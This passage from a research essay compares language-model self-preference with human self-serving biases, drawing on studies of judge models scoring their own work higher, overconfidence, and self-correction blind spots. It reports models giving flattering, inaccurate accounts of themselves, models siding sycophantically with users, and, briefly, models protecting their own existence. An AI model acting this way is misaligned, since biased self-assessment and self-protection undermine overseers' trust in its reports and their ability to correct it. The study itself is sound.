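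Training models to be modest could explain why the medical labels slightly reduced self-preference. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both studies and the labels shifted its judgments in opposite directions. It scored story selections 0.64 points higher when they carried the "own" label, one of the largest gaps among the ten judges. In the medical study, seeing the names reduced its self-preference from 0.78 places to 0.54, though that fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The model's training was the same in both studies, so something about the task or the labels must have made the difference. Scoring the medical answers one at a time, with true and false "your own" labels, would show which.

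### People who are told that a theory is theirs

The closest human experiment is in *The SPOT Effect* (Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides, 2017), where SPOT stands for "spontaneous preference for own theories." Participants read a theory that one imaginary alien species preyed on another, then considered several pieces of evidence and rated how likely the theory was to be true after each one. The experimenters arbitrarily described the theory either as the participant's own or, in the first experiment, as belonging to someone called Alex. Participants thought the theory more likely to be true when it was described as their own, although they had done nothing to come up with it.

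In the three experiments, people who "owned" the theory rated it between 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations higher than people who didn't, according to Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen "owner" would rate the theory above a randomly chosen non-owner about 56% to 60% of the time.

The label that Chae and colleagues used had its largest effect on how much the story elements seemed to depend on each other, raising those scores by 0.57 points, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. That is close to the top of the human range, but the comparison is loose because the human figure reflects differences between people, while the model figure reflects differences between ten models and hundreds of selections. Still, in both cases, a few words about ownership produced a modest preference for something the judge may have had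 no part in making.

Gregg and colleagues predicted their result by reasoning that if people think of themselves as good, and a good theory is a true one, then their own theory should seem true. According to The Psychologist, they saw the result as a sign of how sensitive the mind is to self-enhancing biases. The same reasoning would apply to a model that links its own identity with good. Lehr and colleagues found this link when they assigned models identities in their word-pairing task.

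### What a label effect says about motive

The results for story elements suggest that poor judging and familiar text don't fully explain AI self-preference. Both would affect a selection equally under either label, yet the scores differed. But self-love probably doesn't explain most self-preference either. The medical judges showed a large preference without labels and a slightly smaller one with them, which suggests that the preference came mostly from the text.

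A higher score for "your own selection" is what Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, call an observed effect. Several processes could produce it without a motive, so a label effect also can't show that a judge wants to think well of itself.

One of these is expectation. In *It's Probably Mine*, people responded better to their own objects than to a friend's because they expected their own to come up more often. The researchers describe this as a strategy that people can control. A judge model could have a similar reason to expect good things of its own work, because the label identified the elements as ones it had earlier picked as the most useful for a story. Even a judge that didn't favor itself could reasonably treat this as evidence that the selection met its own standards.

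To test whether expected agreement explains the effect, an experimenter could tell the judge that another model made the selection and that the judge nearly always agrees with that model's choices. If this raised scores as much as "your own selection" did, expected agreement would be enough to explain the effect. If "your own selection" still raised them more, being the author would matter in itself, though the cause could still be a learned association rather than a wish to favor one's own work.

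## Whether models overrate themselves and overlook their own bias

Labels such as "your own selection" affect how a model judges a piece of work, but self-serving attribution, the better-than-average effect and the bias blind spot concern what people believe about themselves. In the closest tests, researchers therefore ask models about their own successes, abilities and biases. The answers are often flattering, but a model may be overconfident about everything or generous to everyone. Its answers show self-favoring only if it judges itself more favorably than it judges others on the same evidence.

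### Explaining success and failure

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, using invented management decisions. In the test for self-serving attribution, each model was told that it had either completed or failed a task. It then rated, from 1 to 7, how much internal factors explained its performance. The score was the rating after success minus the rating after failure, divided by the larger of the two. GPT-4o scored 0.59, about what it would get by answering 7 after success and 3 after failure. The average for all 20 models was 0.24 or less.

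These models are now old, and the test was weak even for them. The model had done nothing, so it had no effort to remember and only the outcome as evidence about causes. Anyone who assumes managers are usually competent would look for an outside cause when a manager fails, as Miller and Ross's account of expectations predicts.

The test also didn't ask about anyone else's success or failure. Two other tests in the survey did compare the model with someone else, and GPT-4o favored itself much less in both. It scored 0.14 on whether it expected better fortune for itself than for another person, and 0.18 on whether it blamed circumstances for its own controversial action but character when someone else did the same thing.

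Models also explain other people's results in a way that would look self-serving if the results were their own. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) found that models tended to credit people's successes to effort or ability and blame their failures on circumstances. GPT-4o may therefore have scored high because it explains anyone's results charitably. The models were less charitable to people from marginalized groups, giving them less credit for success and more blame for failure. The smallest model tested attributed both success and failure mostly to luck and task difficulty.

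A better test would use real outcomes. A model could solve a set of problems, learn which answers were right, and explain its results. A fresh copy could then explain the same results after reading that another model had produced them. If the first model made more excuses than the copy did, that would be self-serving attribution in the psychological sense.

### Confidence that ignores difficulty

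In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted Moore and Healy's quizzes for three models, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models answered science questions in sets of ten, from high school to doctoral level, and estimated how many they had gotten right. On the hardest physics questions, Claude answered 24% correctly, and its estimates were about 65 percentage points too high. When the researchers asked for an estimate without having Claude answer the questions, the error fell to about 17 points.

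Answering first may inflate confidence because whatever led the model to an answer also makes that answer look right. Xu, Wen and colleagues instead propose that working out the answers causes the model to fall back on a standard level of confidence. Neither explanation requires the model to think well of itself.

Like people, the models underestimated themselves on easy questions and overestimated themselves on hard ones. But their confidence changed much less with difficulty than people's did, and Llama's and Claude's hardly changed at all. A model that expected to get 7 out of 10 on every quiz would underestimate itself when it got 9 and overestimate itself when it got 3, so it would reproduce the human pattern without taking difficulty into account. Moore and Healy explain the human pattern as the result of people drawing sensible conclusions from incomplete information, but that explanation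 may not apply to such a model.

These results concern overestimation. Xu, Wen and colleagues also studied overplacement, or misjudging how one compares with others, by asking each model for estimates while it played an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. All three models expected the expert to do better than they would themselves, and the layman to do worse. GPT-4o and Llama also expected the random person to do worse, while Claude expected that person to do about as well as itself. The answers were about equally accurate in every role, so the researchers counted these differences as errors.

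But the layman in this study was a language model playing a layman. A real layman would almost certainly do worse than GPT-4o on doctoral-level physics, so it is reasonable to expect less of laymen. A model that ranks itself below experts and above random people seems to be using what it has learned about those groups. A wish to look good wouldn't explain why it ranks experts above itself.

Newer models are still overconfident, but some of their self-ratings predict errors better than others. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, then rate their confidence, their ability, the effort the task had required and several other things from 1 to 10. Effort ratings were less optimistic than confidence ratings, and for most models, either effort or ability predicted wrong answers better than confidence did. Self-esteem ratings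 were almost useless for predicting accuracy. If models inflated their confidence to seem capable, they would have little reason to report that a task had taken a lot of effort.

Models sometimes underrate themselves too. In *Play Favorites*, human raters found various models' answers about equally faithful to their sources, but Llama judges gave lower scores for faithfulness, particularly to their own answers. A general tendency to overrate oneself can't explain this, though a model could have that tendency and still apply stricter standards to one quality.

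### Claiming to be generous

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, a December 2025 study by Sandro Andric, most directly compares how models describe themselves with what they choose. Andric gave 24 models a 15-item questionnaire about how altruistic they were, and then 17 decisions with one selfish and one generous option. For example, a friend with $100 could keep or donate all of it, and someone with a free Saturday could relax or help a neighbor move. On average, the models claimed to be 77.5% altruistic but chose the generous option 65.6% of the time.

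Eighteen of the 24 models overstated their altruism by at least 5 percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, claiming 89% and showing 56%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed 81% and showed 85%, while Llama 3.1 8B claimed 45% and showed 62%.

However, the two percentages measure different things. The first comes from an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second is a share of choices. A model with this rating need not choose the generous option 77.5% of the time. If Andric had included more decisions that called for large sacrifices, the models would probably have looked more boastful, even if their self-ratings had stayed the same. In Andric's pilot study, which included a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time.

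Andric also framed the decisions as advice to a friend, to discourage evasive answers. Someone who would give away all of their own money might reasonably hesitate to tell a friend to do the same.

Comparing models with each other avoids the problem of different scales, because more generous models should rate themselves as more generous. They tended to, but the correlation was only 0.36 and not statistically significant. With only 24 models, the true correlation could be close to zero or fairly high.

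Andric suggests that training may reward models more for expressing good values than for acting on them, or that models may agree with pleasant descriptions of themselves. Neither tendency is necessarily self-favoring. The study didn't ask models how altruistic others are, and a model that also rated other models and people at 77.5% would have a rosy view of everyone, not just itself.

Malberg and colleagues tested whether models say such things to impress an audience. They had models respond to statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake," after telling them that their answers would either be kept confidential or be made public. GPT-4o scored only 0.09, where 1 would mean admitting to faults in private but denying them in public. Its flattering self-descriptions therefore don't seem to have depended much on who would see them.

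### Preferring its own work to better human work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that the research group Epoch AI took from its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The group judges models' work by the standards it applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met those standards on any task. Models also preferred their own output to better human work.

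This is harmful self-preference, and it matters that it appears in current models doing realistic work. The cause is less clear, because the models also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. A model that can't tell which findings are important may write a report that buries them, then fail to see why a report that opens with them is better. Kruger and Dunning describe the same trouble in people with poor grammar, who can overrate their own grammar without being vain.

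A preference for machine writing could also produce the result. Epoch could test for both causes with Roytburg and colleagues' method, replacing each model's own work with equally flawed work by another model.

### How people miss their own bias

People mostly don't notice when they overrate themselves, so they can't correct for it. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. A second group of students rated themselves at 5.05 and their average classmate at 5.85, so a low opinion of people outside Stanford doesn't fully explain the gap.

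In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Of these, 79 (87%) rated themselves better than average overall. Pronin and colleagues then had them read that 70% to 80% of people do this and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 said it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Another 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

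A third study had pairs of students take a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenters randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The experimenters explained that people tend to do this, then asked how much each student's score had influenced that student's opinion of the test. Students in these pairs rated the influence at 4.30 out of 7 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

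Most of that difference came from the high scorers, who rated their partner at 5.00 and themselves at 3.67. Low scorers rated their partner at 3.60 and themselves at 3.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The high scorers may have been partly right, because low scorers were more certain that the test was bad than high scorers were that it was good.

In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin attributes the blind spot mainly to how people look for bias. People look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts and intentions, but they find nothing because biases usually work outside awareness. They judge other people by their actions. A doctor who accepts gifts from a drug company knows that she never meant to favor its drugs, but she can see what her colleagues prescribe after accepting the same gifts.

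People still show the bias blind spot after learning in detail what someone else was thinking, so it doesn't come only from having more access to their own thoughts. They also give their own thoughts more weight than the other person's. According to Pronin, teaching people how little introspection reveals about bias eliminates the blind spot.

Pronin also thinks that a wish to look good contributes, and the 2002 data partly support this. At San Francisco's airport, 76 travelers said they were less prone than other travelers to biases that raters considered shameful, but not to more respectable ones. They also said they were less prone to biases that are hard to notice in oneself. Across 16 biases, the gap between how travelers rated themselves and others correlated more strongly with how shameful the bias was (0.70) than with how hard it was to notice (0.42, just short of significance). The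 shameful biases tended to be the hard-to-notice ones, so the survey can't fully separate the two explanations.

### What a model might consult about itself

A model may have no intentions to examine, but two other things could mislead it in a similar way. One is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Suppose a model judging résumé summaries chooses its own because the wording is familiar, but its reasoning discusses only clarity and relevance. If the model rereads this reasoning to check for favoritism, it will find none.

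When a model is asked whether it favors its own work, its answer may also come from what it has learned about assistants like itself. Companies train their models to be fair and helpful, and the training data includes many descriptions of assistants as neutral. The model might repeat such a description without considering any of its own verdicts. People would make a similar mistake if they answered based on their reputation rather than on how they had actually judged their own work.

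Recognizing a possible bias isn't always enough to correct it. In Betley and colleagues' tests, Claude sometimes noted its conflict of interest, but its forecasts still leaned toward Anthropic overall.

Researchers could test for a blind spot by showing a model a record of verdicts in which a judge often chose its own answers over better ones. They would tell the model either that it was the judge or that another model was, then ask how likely the judge was to be biased. A lower estimate when the model was told it was the judge would resemble the human blind spot. If the gap grew when the record included the judge's reasoning, that would support an explanation like Pronin's, because the model would be giving the same reasons more credit when told they were its own.

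### Judging as if one didn't know

Another way to correct a bias is to work out what one would have decided without the biasing information. People are bad at this. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 were also bad at it.

They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also wrote versions that mentioned neither, which showed how each model answered when that information was actually missing. The table shows how far the models' answers under various instructions were from these blind answers. The unit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes," so a difference of 1.34 changes the odds by a factor of about 4.

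| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version shown later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and the request to answer as if uninformed moved them furthest. The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, so they made the models somewhat fairer, but not better at predicting their own blind answers. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 at first favored men slightly. When asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it disfavored men by almost three times as much.

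The distances may be less dramatic in practice than they look. A model that is already 99% sure of "yes" can move a long way on this scale without changing its answer. Adding any instruction may also shift a model's answers, so a failure of self-knowledge may not account for the whole distance.

Unlike people, models can consult a copy of themselves that hasn't been told a person's race and gender. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sent a question to a fresh copy. GPT-4.1 used it in 35% of cases when asked to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, and in 24% when told to ignore them. Both GPT-4.1 and Qwen almost never used it when told not to discriminate. That instruction apparently didn't prompt the models to check their answers for bias. But it also didn't mention ignorance, which is what the tool provided, so they may not have connected the tool with the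 instruction.

When the researchers supplied the blind copy's answer, the models usually adopted it, and their answers became fairer. The models also became much less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the merits. In a minority of cases, a model saw what it would have said without knowing the user's opinion and sided with the user anyway. Christian and Mazor call this knowing bias, because the model had the information it needed to correct itself. It may have sided with the user to please them, or because it treated their opinion as evidence.

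Blinding would be easy to use against some kinds of self-preference. In Lehr and colleagues' identity experiments, instructions to be neutral did little, but a copy with no assigned identity couldn't favor it. A label such as "your own selection" is just as easy to remove. Blinding a judge to its own prose is much harder, because the style that might influence it is part of what it has to judge.

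### Errors in a model's own turn

Models can also fail to correct mistakes in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took wrong statements, such as a claim that 1 + 1 = 3, and placed them either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The words were the same in both cases. Tsui measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer and defined the blind spot as:

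blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that weren't trained to reason at length. A model with a blind spot of about this size might correct 80% of errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies. The models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they let stand.

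This looks like a writer who can proofread everyone's work but her own. But the model's task also differs, because correcting an error in the user's message means responding to a claim, while correcting one in its own reply means interrupting itself partway through an answer. Tsui couldn't separate the role from the position of the text, and so limits the conclusion to conversational role, not authorship.

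Tsui traces the problem to training. Most of the ordinary training examples Tsui examined contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction, because people prefer polished answers. Examples from models trained to reason contained many such words. Training one Llama model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they recovered better from errors in their own replies.

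Tsui had planted these errors, so the models hadn't made them. When Tsui instead used mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them in a user's message. So they usually missed the mistake whoever seemed to have made it, either because they lacked the knowledge or because they didn't use it. Roytburg and colleagues likewise found that judges often choose a bad answer no matter which model wrote it.

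Tests that use planted errors may also miss part of the effect. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient toward actions they had just generated, and were much less lenient, or not lenient at all, toward actions by other models or people. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having models review their work in a new session, where it looks like someone else's, but doesn't measure whether this removes the blind spot.

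### Missing a bias and not wanting to see it

In Tsui's experiments, the single word "wait" removed most of the models' blind spot for their own mistakes. If the models had wanted to avoid seeing those mistakes, a reminder probably wouldn't have helped so much. The result suggests instead that they had learned to continue an answer without checking it, and that the word prompted them to check.

Similarly, people stop claiming to be less biased than others after Pronin's lesson teaches them that introspection is a poor way to detect bias. If vanity were the only cause, they would have as much reason to deny their bias after the lesson as before. But the lesson may also make bias less embarrassing by teaching people that it affects everyone without their knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out vanity as a motive.

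Comparing models that underrate their own answers with models that overrate theirs is one way to test whether a motive affects which biases they notice. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers much less often than equally good ones, while LongCat-Flash-Chat did the opposite. If models simply can't observe their own biases, both should be equally unaware of them. If a model wanted to think well of its work, it should notice a bias against itself more readily than a bias in its favor.

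## Whether choice, effort, ownership and threat affect models as they affect people

If people favor themselves because of a motive, how much they do it should depend on what is at stake for them. People tend to value things more after working on them or owning them, and the Cornell students favored themselves after failing a word test but not after passing one. If models favor themselves for similar reasons, similar conditions should change their judgments too.

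### Building something oneself

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) gave 52 people at a university a plain black storage box. Some assembled it from a kit, while others inspected one already built. Each person then bid for their box. The experimenters drew a price at random and sold the box at that price to anyone who had bid at least as much, so people did best by bidding what the box was worth to them. Builders bid an average of 78 cents, and the others bid 48 cents.

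The boxes were identical, so the builders weren't paying extra for a design they had chosen, and few people would buy a storage box to show it off. But the sample was small, and the difference only just reached statistical significance.

A second experiment measured how far people overrate what they make. People who folded a paper frog or crane bid an average of 23 cents for it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same frogs and cranes, and 27 cents for ones made by experienced folders. Another 14 students bid an average of 19 cents for cranes they had folded and guessed that the average student would bid 21. They apparently thought others would value the cranes about as highly as they did. Similarly, a judge model scores its own answer higher than other judges do.

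One explanation is effort justification, the idea that people value a thing more the harder they worked for it. Norton and colleagues argue that the work also has to succeed. They put 118 students in pairs, gave each student a small Lego set, and had them bid on their own set and their partner's. Students who had built their set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's. Students who had built their set and then taken it apart didn't bid significantly more for their own, and neither did students who had received theirs ready-built. In another experiment, the effect also disappeared when people didn't finish building.

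In the Lego experiment, the students who took their sets apart had worked on them and handled every brick, so effort and familiarity don't seem to be enough to explain the results. The students with ready-built sets had a set of their own, so having one doesn't seem to be enough either. However, each group had only about 40 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either group.

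Norton and colleagues think that finishing something makes people feel capable. *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012) also links the effect to feelings of competence. This would make it closely related to the biases that the motivational account describes. But part of the effect may not require self-regard, because it also appears in animals that probably have no opinion of their own competence. Norton and colleagues cite experiments in which rats and starlings preferred food that had taken effort to get.

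No published experiment seems to have separated effort from authorship in a language model. In the usual test of self-preference, the model that wrote an answer also did whatever work went into it, so the test can't distinguish their effects. The judge also usually sees only the finished text, in a new conversation with no record of the work. When Chae and colleagues labeled story elements as a judge's own selection, scores rose even for selections the judge had never made. Believing that it is the author can therefore raise a judge's scores even when it made no effort, but this doesn't show whether effort would add to the effect.

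Effort has no obvious equivalent in a model. The closest is probably the length of its reasoning, but long reasoning often means that a problem is hard. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, models' ratings of how much effort a task had taken helped to predict their wrong answers. A sensible model might therefore trust an answer less after working hard on it, the reverse of the IKEA effect.

Researchers could keep the final answer the same and vary the record of work before it. One copy of a model would see a short draft before the answer, and another would see a long series of failed attempts. If the model scored the answer higher after the long record only when researchers presented the work as its own, that would resemble the IKEA effect. If the long record raised the score whoever had done the work, the model might just be treating effort as a sign of quality.

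### Owning something

People ask for more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, even if they didn't make it. Kahneman and others studied this endowment effect in 1990.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for this effect in language models that reason before they answer. They described the same ordinary objects to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and asked what it would sell each one for and what it would pay for it. They measured the effect as:

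endowment effect = average selling price − average buying price

People usually ask for more when selling something than they offer when buying it, but Qwen3's selling prices were lower than its buying prices. They also stayed lower overall when Tak and colleagues reworded the task. The team found similar trends in other reasoning models.

They suggest that training models to be helpful makes them default to fair prices. This could explain why the effect was reversed and not just absent, since a seller anxious not to overcharge will ask for too little and a buyer anxious not to underpay will offer too much. Qwen3 also showed little loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, which is a common explanation of the endowment effect in people. This could explain why Qwen3 didn't overprice its goods, but not why it underpriced them.

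The result doesn't show that models think less of what belongs to them. A price affects the buyer, so a polite seller may ask for less than she thinks her bicycle is worth. Scoring a poem doesn't cost anyone money, and all ten of Chae and colleagues' judges scored work higher when it was labeled as theirs. The ownership also existed only in the prompt, so the model had nothing to sell. But people rated a theory as more likely to be true after an experimenter merely told them it was theirs, so imaginary ownership can be enough to affect a judgment.

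### Choosing freely

Psychologists have long thought that people are more attached to what they chose to do than to what someone told them to do. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions clash. Suppose a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an argument for them. If a professor ordered her to, the order explains why she wrote it. If she agreed freely, she has to reconcile what she wrote with what she believes, and the easiest way may be to decide that higher fees aren't so bad.

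On some versions of the theory, a person is protecting her view of herself as sensible and consistent. An effect of choice would then be evidence that a self is involved. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for such an effect in GPT-4o. They had the model write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated essay about the normal distribution. They then told it that they were moving on to a separate task and asked it to rate Putin's leadership and record according to its true perceptions.

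In half the trials, the researchers told GPT-4o which kind of essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that they already had more of one kind, so the other would be more useful. Experiments on people use the same method because nearly everyone then writes the essay the experimenters need but still feels that they chose to. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings of Putin in standard deviations, where higher is more favorable.

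| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Writing about Putin changed the ratings a great deal even when GPT-4o had no choice. When the model had supposedly chosen, the change relative to the unrelated essays was about a third larger in both directions.

Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the change may occur because a model continues a conversation consistently with what came before, so early praise for Putin may lead to more praise later. But they argue that this wouldn't make the model sensitive to choice. They also checked whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose, and so persuaded itself more. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated 600 essays for quality and positivity, and adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. Lehr and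 colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of the human sense of self, though not that it has consciousness or free will.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the ratings would change no matter who had written the essay. They repeated the first part of the study, but sometimes supplied the essay themselves. The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay. A person has no need to justify an essay that someone else wrote, so the basic change in ratings doesn't seem to require dissonance. But Cummins and colleagues didn't vary choice, so they didn't test the result that Lehr and colleagues had relied on most. On choice, they argued only that small changes in a prompt often have large effects on models. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*,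 rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human, and offered new data that they say invalidate the objection.

The instructions differed in more than whether they offered a choice. The free-choice version also told GPT-4o which essay would be more useful and why, and this extra context may have affected its later answers. Testing other wordings of the same offer would show how much this matters.

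### Whether choice matters to people

A bigger problem for the analogy is that people may not show the effect either. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. At most of the universities, students who opposed a tuition increase wrote arguments for one. The experimenters reminded some of these students that they were free to decline and instructed others to write. A third group wrote about other policies the university might consider.

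The reminder made students feel freer to decline. Those who received it rated their freedom at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 for those under instruction. But it did not change their opinions. Support for the increase averaged 2.60 out of 9 among students who had a choice and 2.66 among those who did not. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.04 standard deviations, so any effect in the predicted direction is likely to be small. The 1983 experiment on which Vaidis and colleagues based theirs reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, with ten people in each group.

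Some defenders of dissonance theory replied that students under instruction still felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues answered that people in the low-choice groups of nine earlier studies felt even freer, yet researchers still counted those results as support for the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, most of which averaged fewer than 20 people per condition, so their estimates are very uncertain. They don't claim to have disproved the theory, since they tested only one of the methods psychologists use to study it.

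If the large replication is right, GPT-4o behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like the students. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the model absorbed the effect from human language. But if free choice doesn't change people's opinions in this way, their everyday writing is unlikely to contain the pattern. People do often write that choice matters, though. Psychologists have described the effect for decades, and it is common sense that someone who volunteers an argument probably believes it more than someone who was told to write it. GPT-4o may have learned from such writing how a person is supposed to react. In that case, its sensitivity to choice is only weak evidence that it has anything like a self.

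The critics could still be right that the students felt too free. If so, the analogy would still hold, but it would depend on a human effect that 39 laboratories failed to produce.

People and GPT-4o do share a simpler effect, which is that arguing for a position shifts their views toward it. The students who argued for higher fees, with or without a choice, supported them more than the third group, which averaged 2.14. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations for those with a choice. Vaidis and colleagues consider dissonance a possible cause, but the students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons for an increase. That would resemble GPT-4o's situation, since it rated Putin with a page of arguments already in the conversation. The model's change was far larger in standard deviations, partly because its answers vary so little.

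People can also become attached to a course of action once they have started it, as when a company keeps funding a failing project because the project is already under way. Similarly, Khullar and colleagues found that models rate work more leniently when it appears as their own earlier output.

### Wanting a particular conclusion

Some of the better evidence that self-serving bias in people is motivated comes from threats to self-esteem, but nobody seems to have tested whether such threats make a judge model favor its own work. The closest research concerns political opinions, where people often want their own side to be right.

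In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of human motivated reasoning with ten models. In one of the original studies, people gave their opinion of an energy law after learning what the political parties thought of it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation sided with their party more than people who didn't expect to. Others expected to have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them aim for accuracy. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same materials and checked whether their answers changed between conditions in the same way as people's.

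The models mostly did not match people. GPT-4o mini had the strongest match, with a rank correlation of 0.53 in the energy study, but its correlation in another study was −0.26. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, the model gave too few answers for a fair comparison. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few in all four studies.

These results are weak evidence about self-favoring. The models were told to justify their party affiliation, but they had none to defend. People in the original studies already had loyalties, and the experimenters only had to remind them. Pate and colleagues cite other research in which models that were assigned a personality or political affiliation showed something like motivated reasoning. This fits with Lehr and colleagues' later experiments, in which models favored whichever identity a one-line instruction gave them. In both cases, the models may have been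 playing the role they were assigned.

The human studies also involved loyalty to a group. A model might show no bias toward either party's energy policy and still defend its own summary of a news article.

### Reports of motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models directly how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models used the whole scale and gave similar ratings when asked again. They tended to give high ratings to programming tasks and low ones to repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion.

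When a model had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out, it was more likely to choose the one it had rated higher in a separate conversation. Another language model graded the results, and models tended to do better on tasks they had rated highly. The correlation was 0.33, which Nahum and colleagues say is similar to what psychologists find in people.

Short messages before a task also changed the ratings. A promise of $1,000 raised them, and a warning that effort would make no difference lowered them. Models mostly avoided tasks that the researchers described as futile, and they put less effort into tasks after a message saying that effort was futile. Encouraging messages had mixed effects on the quality of the work.

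Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but say this doesn't imply inner experience. A skeptic could reply that the models have learned which tasks people find tedious and how people respond to money. A model that can't spend $1,000 may still predict that a person offered the money would sound keen. The link between the models' motivation ratings and their performance could also arise because models can roughly predict what they are good at. Their ratings depended partly on how much mastery and how little fear of a task they reported, and a model that has mastered a task should do it well whether or not it is motivated.

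Even if the ratings measure something like motivation, it is motivation to do a task. That is different from a wish to think well of oneself, since someone can be keen to garden and still have a low opinion of their own garden.

### Motives without feelings

Nobody knows whether language models have feelings, so if the definition of motive required feelings, the experiments couldn't settle whether models have motives. Such a definition might not help much with people either. In the tuition experiment, students who argued against their own views felt more conflicted than the third group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among the students who had a choice, those who felt more conflicted supported the increase less. If discomfort had made them change their minds, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps the firmest opponents of higher fees felt the most conflict and were also the hardest to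 persuade. Whatever the reason, how conflicted students felt didn't indicate which of them had a motive to change their views.

A definition based on what a motive does is easier to test. A motive can lead to several different actions, and satisfying it through one makes the others less likely. A thirsty person will look for a tap, buy a drink or ask a friend for one, and will lose interest in the other options after drinking. An association, such as thinking of butter on hearing "bread", persists whether or not the person has just eaten.

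By this standard, models' tendency to pair their own names with pleasant words is still only an association, because nobody has shown that it varies with anything like a need. GPT-4o's response to choice is also hard to count as a wish to think well of itself, because it concerned Putin rather than itself, and the model may have been imitating how people are supposed to behave. Hao and Ho's models come closer, because their decisions depended on whether what they had learned to call "I" would survive, but they were protecting their existence rather than a good opinion of themselves.

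Researchers could test for self-regard by telling a model that it had come near the bottom of a programming contest, then asking it to compare its own essays with equally good ones by another model. They would tell a second copy that some other model had done badly, because bad news about any model might change a judge's verdicts. They would tell a third copy about its own failure and then about its success at translation. If the model had something like a wish to think well of itself, the failure should make it favor its own essays more, and the success should undo some of that.

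But models are trained on many stories about wounded pride, so a model could produce the same pattern by playing a character whose feelings were hurt. Looking inside the model might help distinguish the two. Researchers could search for internal activity that rises after failure and falls after success, then suppress it. If the model stopped both favoring its own essays and making excuses about the contest, a single internal state would be producing both behaviors. This still wouldn't settle whether the state belonged to the model or to a character it was playing, but it would be much better evidence of a motive than a high score for its own work.
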